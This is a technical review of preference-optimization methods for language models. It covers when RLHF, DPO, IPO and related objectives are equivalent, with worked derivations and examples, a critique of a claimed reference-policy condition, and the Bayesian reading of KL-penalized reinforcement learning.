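# Formal equivalences among preference-optimization objectives, and whether the variety of methods is real

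## Training on preferences, and what it means for two methods to be the same

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements about which of several responses to a prompt is better. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers use preference optimization for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which are easier for people to recognise when comparing responses than to define with rules.

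Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for training models on preferences, and mathematical results connect many of them. Some results show that two methods minimize the same quantity, while others show only that one general formula covers both.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) is the product of these steps:

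π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The distribution π is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Two networks with different internal parameters can compute the same policy.

The training data are comparisons. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write each one as a triplet (x, y_w, y_l) of a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. Studies have collected these comparisons in different ways. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short movie clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to choose the best of four text continuations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human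 feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The judgements are noisy, and those contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

To turn noisy comparisons into a number for each response, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a reward r(x, y) for every response and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

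P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 in reward raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 4 raises it to 98%. Chess ratings work the same way, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* points out, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Two consequences of the model matter for any claim of equivalence. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. And no Bradley-Terry reward can represent preferences that run in a circle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

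Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a network, usually a copy of the language model changed to output a single number. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the winning response scores well above the losing one.

### The KL penalty and the two stages of RLHF

A reward model is reliable only on text resembling the text it has seen. A policy that chases its score without restraint soon produces responses far outside that range, so developers add a penalty for distance from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the KL divergence:

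KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and the order of its arguments matters. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.37, and the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is 0.51. If the policy drops the second response, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite. Forward KL penalizes a policy for leaving out responses that the reference produces, while reverse KL penalizes it for producing responses that the reference makes unlikely. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty. A heavier penalty drastically reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence shrank much more slowly. A policy can therefore stay close to its reference as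 measured by reverse KL while rarely producing many of the reference's responses.

With the penalty in place, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π, and a larger β holds the policy nearer the reference. Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty more than one job. It keeps some randomness in the responses, it stops the policy from leaving the region where the reward model is valid, and in their experiments on writing style it was the only thing that asked for coherent, on-topic text, since the labelers judged style alone. If every policy is available, the objective has a single maximum:

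π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted according to its reward. If the reference policy makes two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the better of the two with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.25.

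In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers seek this optimum in two stages. They first fit the reward model, then train the policy against it, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network, the critic, predicted. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT from GPT-3. They fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO on 31,000 more, subtracting a KL penalty from the reward at every token. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

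In that work, PPO training lowered scores on some public benchmarks, so the team added a third term to the objective to raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. The models they named InstructGPT were trained with this term. J(π) does not include it, so a theorem about J(π) describes InstructGPT only approximately.

### Many methods, and a reason to count them carefully

PPO takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, and researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by writing the preference loss directly in terms of the policy. Many related methods soon followed theirs, which is called DPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label on single responses. SimPO drops the reference policy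 and divides log-probabilities by the length of the response. GRPO keeps reinforcement learning but replaces PPO's critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in one code base; of the 20 that Li lists as DPO and its variants, 19 date from 2024. Most of the original papers report an improvement over earlier methods, but on their own base models, data and tests, so the reported gains do not establish whether the methods are genuinely different. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, asks when two of them should count as different.

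Whether the methods really differ affects what their success tells us about aligned behaviour, as well as which software a practitioner chooses. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable when relevantly different underlying means can produce it, and the success of many training methods looks like evidence that aligned behaviour is such a property. If the methods are the same solution with different names, that evidence is weaker than the number of methods suggests.

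### Five senses of sameness

Let A and B be methods with losses L_A and L_B, each a function of the policy. (Negating an objective to be maximized turns it into a loss.) "A and B are the same" can mean any of the following, ordered from strictest to loosest.

1. Same loss: L_A(π) = a · L_B(π) + b for every policy π, where a > 0 and neither a nor b depends on the policy.
2. Same ideal optimum: one and the same policy minimizes both losses when every policy is available and data are unlimited.
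3. Same optimum within a model class: for a given limited set of policies, the same member of the set minimizes both losses.
4. Same ranking: A scores response y above response y′ exactly when B does, though the two policies may give the responses different probabilities.
5. Same trained model: real training runs of A and B end in policies no further apart than two runs of A alone.

The last sense is the loosest because it requires only that the outcomes match, whatever the formulas. But meeting one sense does not always guarantee meeting the next, and most confusion about equivalence results comes from assuming it does.

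An identical loss guarantees the most. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, give a good example, which for a single prompt reads

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the KL-regularized reward and minimizing the reverse KL divergence from π* are the same problem, whatever the network can represent. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change which policy has the lowest loss. Methods whose losses differ only in these ways therefore have the same optimum and produce the same ranking within every model class, including the class of all policies.

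Rearranging terms shows that two methods are the same only if it makes their whole losses match. Gaikwad regroups the four log-probabilities in the margin of SPPO, a method derived from game theory, until they match those in DPO's margin (the difference between the scores of the two responses). This shows that the two methods share a margin, but whether their losses agree also depends on the function each method applies to it.

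A shared ideal optimum is a weaker result. The forward divergence KL(π*‖π) and the reverse divergence KL(π‖π*), used as losses, have the same ideal optimum because both reach zero only at π = π*. RLHF and DPO also share an ideal optimum, provided that human preferences obey the Bradley-Terry model and the two methods use the same reference policy and the same β. "Unlimited data" must also include data about every response. A theorem in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO has a unique optimum for given preference probabilities, a given reference policy, and a given distribution of compared responses, as long as that distribution gives every response some chance of appearing. If the preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly, the optimum is the same for every such distribution. If they do not, DPO's optimum can differ from one distribution to another.

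Two methods that share an optimum when the model can represent any policy may have different optima when it can represent only some. Suppose, for example, that there are three responses with target probabilities π* = (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), and that the model can represent only two policies, an even one, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a lopsided one, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05).

| Policy | Forward KL(π*‖π) | Reverse KL(π‖π*) |
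|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Lopsided | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL selects the even policy, which produces the nearly worthless middle response a third of the time. Reverse KL selects the lopsided one, which almost never produces one of the two good responses. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows the textbook version, in which a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with more than one peak. Forward KL spreads the curve over all the peaks, while reverse KL concentrates it on one. Ji and colleagues regard the limited case as the realistic one for language models and argue that DPO corresponds to the forward direction and RLHF to the reverse.

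The converse fails too, at least for a single class. If the model could represent only one policy, all losses would have the same optimum within that class, whatever their ideal optima. But if two losses agree within every possible class, they must have the same ideal optimum, because the class of all policies is one of those classes. They must also agree on which of any two policies is better, because any two policies form a class. They therefore rank all policies in the same order, which is nearly as strong as being the same loss.

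Two methods with the same optimal policy and the same reference policy rank responses identically by implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). But methods can rank responses identically and still have different optimal policies, so identical ranking is the weaker result. In the example with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and a reward gap of 1, both optimal policies rank the better response first, but the policy at β = 1 produces the worse response 27% of the time and the policy at β = 0.25 produces it 2% of the time.

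A ranking by implicit reward also doesn't determine which response the model will usually give. Suppose the reference model favours the worse response by nine to one, and the better response's implicit reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy still produces the worse response about 77% of the time. Gaikwad calls methods equivalent if they give identical preference orderings and identical optimal decisions, and adds that equivalent methods can have gradients of different sizes and converge to different parameter values. Methods that are equivalent in this sense may therefore produce different trained models.

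Experiments have to settle whether two methods yield the same trained model, because training runs for a finite time from a particular starting point. Rafailov and colleagues had a model continue movie reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure both terms of J(π), the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Over a sweep of 22 runs covering several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. If, as they say, the two methods optimize the same objective, the gap must come from how well each one optimizes it, and different tuning of PPO might have narrowed it.

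Forward and reverse KL can produce different models during training even when the model can represent the target exactly. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares them in this case and finds that within a few gradient steps reverse KL can move the probability onto a subset of the responses that the target makes likely. Nearly everyone stops training early, so the difference remains in the final model. Two algorithms with the same loss can also differ, because they may estimate it in different ways. PPO samples from a policy that changes during training, while the algorithm of Ji and colleagues samples from the fixed supervised model and reweights the samples. Ji and colleagues prove that the two improve the policy in the same direction only asymptotically, as the number of samples grows.

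Comparisons of trained models must also account for variation between runs of the same method. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO five times and obtained a mean score of 49.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. A two-point difference between single runs of DPO and a variant would therefore be weak evidence that the methods differ. Equal scores do not prove that two models are the same, since each can solve half of the problems without solving the same ones. Even when trained policies do match, their losses may be unrelated, because almost any two methods will produce similar policies after a few small steps from the same starting model.

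### Belonging to one family

A different kind of result expresses several methods as cases of one formula. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write a family of losses as the average of Ψ(z), where z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, and Ψ is a convex function chosen by the designer. Setting Ψ(z) = −log σ(z) gives the DPO loss, and setting Ψ(z) = (z − 1)² gives the IPO loss.

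Training with the two functions has opposite effects on a pair that the model already separates well. At a margin of 5, DPO's loss is about 0.007 and keeps falling as the margin grows, so a training step widens the margin slightly. IPO's loss there is 16, and a training step narrows the margin. Belonging to the same family means that both losses depend on the policy only through this margin, and any theorem about the whole family applies to both. It does not make them the same in any of the five senses.

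Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, a strictly more general approach that trains a model towards a target distribution chosen in advance. General results about distribution matching therefore apply to RLHF, but RLHF's successes and failures need not extend to other forms of distribution matching. Raheja and Pochhi hold that the apparent diversity of methods reduces to choices along three axes: the model of preference, the form of regularization, and the source of the data. Methods that differ on those axes are still different methods. A common formula is informative only to the extent that it excludes some losses, since a sufficiently general formula will cover any two.

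## How DPO is derived from the RLHF objective

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective by a change of variables that replaces the reward with an expression in terms of the policy. The two methods therefore have the same optimum under certain conditions, which real training only partly meets.

### From the objective to the loss

The derivation begins by finding the best policy for a given reward. For a single prompt x, the KL-regularized objective is

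J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) added up to one. They add up to Z(x), so dividing each of them by Z(x) produces a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimize is then KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), so the minimum is where the divergence is zero, at π = π*:

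π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

The next step solves the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

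r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β · log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β · log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

The intractable sum has gone. What remains are the probabilities of two particular responses, which a language model can compute.

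Finally, Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy π in the place of the unknown π* and choose the policy that makes the observed preferences most likely. This gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

The DPO loss is the loss of the reward model in RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward r. DPO therefore fits a reward model whose optimal policy is the network being trained, so the reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary. The partition function, which cancels when two responses are compared, also cancels for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

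A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. Each pair is weighted by β · σ(−m), where the margin m is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and small when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

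### Why a constant added to the reward makes no difference

DPO never recovers the term β · log Z(x), and it doesn't need to. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by some f(x) that depends on the prompt but not the response. Adding f(x) doesn't change the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so comparisons can't be used to distinguish equivalent rewards. The optimal policy π* also stays the same, because its numerator and Z(x) are both multiplied by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. A bonus for long answers, by contrast, would change the reward differences and therefore the policy.

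DPO can only express rewards of the form β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), but it can still represent every class of equivalent rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class contains exactly one reward of this form if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces it. It is unique because two rewards of this form in the same class would differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), so their policies would differ by the factor exp(f(x)/β) on every response. Since each policy's probabilities add up to one, that factor must be 1.

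### Three responses by both routes

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards ln 32, ln 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer A to B with probability 32/(32 + 2) = 16/17, A to C with probability 32/33, and B to C with probability 2/3.

RLHF first fits a reward model to these probabilities. Odds of 16 to 1 for A over B mean a reward difference of ln 16, and odds of 2 to 1 for B over C mean a difference of ln 2. If the reward of C is set at 0, the rewards of A, B and C are again ln 32, ln 2 and 0. In the second stage, the optimal policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by 32, 2 and 1, then divided by the sum of the products, Z = 35/3, which gives 32/35, 2/35 and 1/35.

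This policy scores 2.46 on the objective J, compared with 2.37 for a policy that always produces A and 1.39 for the unchanged reference. Always producing A would earn more reward, but the extra KL penalty outweighs the gain.

DPO works on the pairs directly. If people prefer the first response of a pair with probability p, the average loss on that pair at margin m is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

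The slope of the loss is σ(m) − p, so the minimum is where σ(m) = p, which means m = log(p/(1 − p)). With a uniform reference and β = 1, the margin m is the log of the ratio of the policy's two probabilities. At the minimum, A is therefore 16 times as probable as B and 32 times as probable as C, while B is twice as probable as C. The only distribution with these ratios gives A, B and C probabilities of 32/35, 2/35 and 1/35.

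| Response | Reward | Policy by either route | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.47 | 0.914 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.057 | −1.76 |
| C | 0 | 0.029 | −2.46 |

Every implicit reward is 2.46 below the original reward, and 2.46 is log Z, the constant that DPO leaves out.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the rule for any reference policy and any β. If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, then perfect optimization of either the RLHF or the DPO objective leads to

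π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

### The conditions

The two routes lead to the same policy, and that policy is the right one for people's actual preferences, if all of the following hold.

1. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Every policy and every reward function is available.
3. The reference policy gives every response some probability, and the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt.
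4. The data are unlimited, so the labels for each pair appear in their true proportions.
5. Both methods reach the exact optimum, with the same reference policy and the same β.

The literature usually gives only the Bradley-Terry model as the condition for this equivalence. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, states that under this model the two objectives share their optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the same condition but add that the correspondence holds more generally. It does so because DPO changes the variables in the reward model's loss, which is valid for any labels. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three, so that no Bradley-Terry reward fits. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal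 and both methods leave a uniform reference policy unchanged. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, both methods give A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 (again with β = 1), even though people usually prefer C to A. Without Bradley-Terry preferences, then, the two methods still agree, but their shared answer depends on which pairs people compared.

The derivation needs the second condition because it minimizes over all distributions. A network of fixed size cannot represent all of them, so the optima of the RLHF and DPO objectives can differ.

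Coverage requires the reference model to give every response enough probability, because, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. The comparisons must also connect all the responses, directly or indirectly. In the three-response example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough, because the ratios 16 and 2 multiply to give the ratio between A and C, 32. If people compare only A with B, DPO's loss fixes the ratio between those two, but C can have any probability between 0 and 1. The same is true of RLHF, because its reward model can give C any reward. Both methods still have the same possible optima, but two training runs may not reach the same one.

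Real data usually has such gaps. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that there are almost always too few constraints to determine a unique optimum, and that controlling the ratio between two responses does not keep the probability of either one near its reference value. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example in which the dataset happens to omit certain responses and the model can express only some rewards. With a small β, DPO then extrapolates wrongly to the missing responses and lowers the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset.

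The fourth condition matters because the minimum is at m = log(p/(1 − p)) only if the labels disagree in the right proportion. If the true preference is 80% and three people label the pair, there is a 52% chance that all three choose the same response, and a pair with only one label can't show any disagreement. According to Chen and colleagues, the vast majority of datasets in 2024 came from single raters or gave only the aggregated preference. When all of a pair's labels agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Formal work on finite datasets may therefore have to assume that a minimum exists, as *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) does.

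The last condition, exact optimization, matters for interpreting the 2023 movie-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO reached higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large and ranked them with the sentiment classifier, which gave six training pairs per opening. The result is now mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a simple classification loss could optimize the RLHF objective well. The experiment could not test whether the exact optima coincide, because neither method was guaranteed to reach its optimum. The classifier also labelled the pairs without noise, so the labels did not follow Bradley-Terry probabilities.

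### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the usual account omits a condition. For a pair in which people prefer y_w, they define

δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

which is positive when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. If Δr is the preferred response's lead in reward, the RLHF optimum has

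δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

When the reference policy favours the less preferred response strongly enough, the KL penalty outweighs the reward and δ* is negative, which means the RLHF optimum still favours that response. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data. They argue that when δ* is negative, RLHF stops at that value while DPO keeps increasing δ.

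The claim about RLHF is right, but the conclusion about DPO fails when the labels appear in their true proportions. With δ_ref = −2, Δr = 1 and β = 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time, and the reference policy gives it 12% of the probability that the two responses share. The RLHF optimum has δ* = −2 + 1 = −1, which raises that share to 27%. DPO's average loss on the pair is lowest when the margin, β · (δ − δ_ref), equals Δr, which also gives δ = −1. This result does not depend on the sign of δ. Raising δ further to 0 would increase the average loss from 0.58 to 0.66, and raising it to 1 would increase the loss to 0.86, because the 27% of labels that favour the other response would add more and more loss.

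The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from y_l to y_w, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they include only the labels where y_w wins. If people prefer y_w with probability p, a small increase h in the margin lowers the loss from those labels by about p(1 − p)h and raises the loss from the opposite labels by the same amount, so the two effects cancel, as they must at a minimum.

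The calculation would be correct for a dataset in which y_w was marked as preferred in every label. But then it would also apply to pairs that satisfy the condition, because with one-sided labels the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the reference policy. The condition therefore doesn't separate cases where the optima agree from cases where they differ. The proof also compares methods with different information, since it assumes RLHF has the true reward and DPO has only one-sided labels. A reward model fitted to the same labels without regularization would have no finite optimum either.

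Other passages of the paper support this conclusion. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ*. When they derive their own method, they write DPO's optimum as δ_ref + Δr/β, the same expression as for RLHF. The earlier theorem by Chen and colleagues also gives perfect DPO and perfect RLHF the same ratio, with no restriction on which response is more likely.

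### What remains of the objection

The condition from Yang and colleagues is still a useful test of whether the shared optimum ranks the preferred response first, which neither method guarantees. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs failed the test. The correction Δr/β averaged only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69.

That percentage depends on how they measured the reward. An average correction of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02, which in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a preference of 50.5%, or near indifference. The reward scores were probably on a smaller scale than the formula requires, and rescaling them would lower the failure rate. Response length also matters, since a longer response usually has a lower total probability, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses tend to be longer. On another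 dataset, they estimated that a perfectly trained policy would rank between 67% and 100% of pairs correctly for Google's Gemma 7B IT, depending on β.

Actual models did much worse. The four that Chen and colleagues tested this way ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after adjustment for length. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from training that ends far from the optimum, and the fading gradient that Yang and colleagues describe helps explain this. If δ_ref = −50 and β = 0.1, the margin has to grow from 0 to 5 before DPO can make the preferred response the more probable one, and the factor σ(−m) in the pair's weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.007 along the way. Chen and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of the loss, which for this pair would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset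 of helpful and harmless dialogue. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss reached its lowest point, after which the model began to overfit.

There is good evidence that DPO suffers from a poor reference policy. Yang and colleagues trained reference models on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then applied DPO and their own method, CPO, to the rest. CPO adds a margin that is larger when the reference policy makes the two responses less probable. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of conversational ability, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. These results aren't evidence that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because the experiment included no policy trained by RLHF, and CPO changes the objective on purpose.

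DPO and RLHF behave differently in practice when all the labels for a pair agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the ideal reward difference is then infinite, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is. The KL penalty therefore has no effect on that pair. In RLHF, a real reward model gives finite rewards, partly because developers regularize it, so the KL penalty in the second stage still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and lacks this protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO for this reason. Its loss has a finite optimum even when all the labels agree.

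## KL-penalized reinforcement learning read as Bayesian inference

The optimal policy that RLHF and DPO share has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that Bayesian inference is the best way to understand the second stage of RLHF, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for it. Their mathematics is correct, and it gives several very different algorithms a common target. But almost any policy fits the Bayesian description, so that alone cannot show that two methods agree.

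### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before considering the evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior.

The optimum of the KL-regularized objective, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), has the same structure. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, Z(x) is the total probability of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the earlier example with three responses, the rewards ln 32, ln 2 and 0 give likelihoods in the ratio 32 : 2 : 1 at β = 1. If the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of a third each, the products of prior and likelihood are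 3.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so the posterior gives A about 73% and the other two about 14% each. B and C have equal posterior probabilities because B has twice the likelihood of C but half its prior probability.

A likelihood has to be the probability of some event. The derivation therefore introduces a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, and defines

P(O = 1 | x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β)

Probabilities cannot exceed one, so rewards cannot exceed zero. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the posterior. The optimal policy is then the reference policy's distribution over responses, conditioned on O = 1.

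For some rewards, O has a plain meaning. In an example from Korbak, Perez and Buckley, r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and O is the event that it is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, and they are inoffensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Rejection sampling reaches the same distribution without training, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability equal to its likelihood of being inoffensive.

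### How the training objective follows

We cannot compute the posterior directly because Z(x) is intractable. A standard solution is variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior, usually measured by reverse KL. In RLHF, the family is the set of policies the network can represent.

The derivation starts from the log of the total probability of the evidence, then multiplies and divides by the trainable policy π:

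log Z(x) = log Σ_y π(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x)]

The right-hand side is the log of an average over responses from π. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so for a single prompt

log Z(x) ≥ E[r(x, y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref) = J(π)/β

Statisticians call the quantity on the right the evidence lower bound. It falls short of log Z(x) by exactly KL(π‖π*), so J(π) equals −β · KL(π‖π*) plus a constant, the identity that Ji and colleagues use. In the three-response example with a uniform reference and β = 1, always producing A scores 0.09 below the maximum of J and the unchanged reference scores 1.07 below it, and these gaps equal the two policies' KL divergences from the posterior.

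Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty for practical reasons, such as keeping the text coherent. In the Bayesian derivation, the penalty arises automatically as the term through which the prior enters the bound. The derivation also requires the penalty to be a reverse KL divergence from the reference policy.

### The older derivation for sequences of decisions

The optimality variable comes from research on control. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step an agent takes in an environment its own optimality variable, which equals 1 with probability exp(reward). Given that all of these variables equal 1, the probability of a sequence of events is proportional to its probability in the environment times exp(total reward). Levine concedes that the definition may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary" and justifies it by the natural posterior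 it produces. With a uniform prior over actions, the method maximizes reward plus the entropy (randomness) of the policy. Korbak describes the KL-regularized objective as a generalization in which a pretrained language model replaces the uniform prior.

Inference and control can give different results when the environment is random, because conditioning on optimality makes good luck more probable as well as good actions. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. With equal priors and β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 15.7 for the gamble and 2.7 for the guaranteed reward. Conditioning on optimality therefore selects the gamble 85% of the time, although its average reward is only 0.5. Levine corrects this by holding the environment fixed and optimizing only the policy, which lowers the probability of gambling to 38%. The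 problem can arise when a language model uses tools or browses websites, but not when it writes a single response, because each new state is then just the text so far plus the chosen token.

### Why reward maximization collapses

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because expected reward does not reward variety. They cite reports that maximizing reward made text less fluent and less diverse in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes collapse to the objective itself and finds that the usual explanations, insufficient exploration and weak regularization, are incomplete.

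As β approaches zero, the evidence overwhelms the prior, but the prior still determines how probability is divided among responses tied for the highest reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In this case, the posterior approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct, so correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Expected reward alone does not favor this policy over one that always gives the same correct answer.

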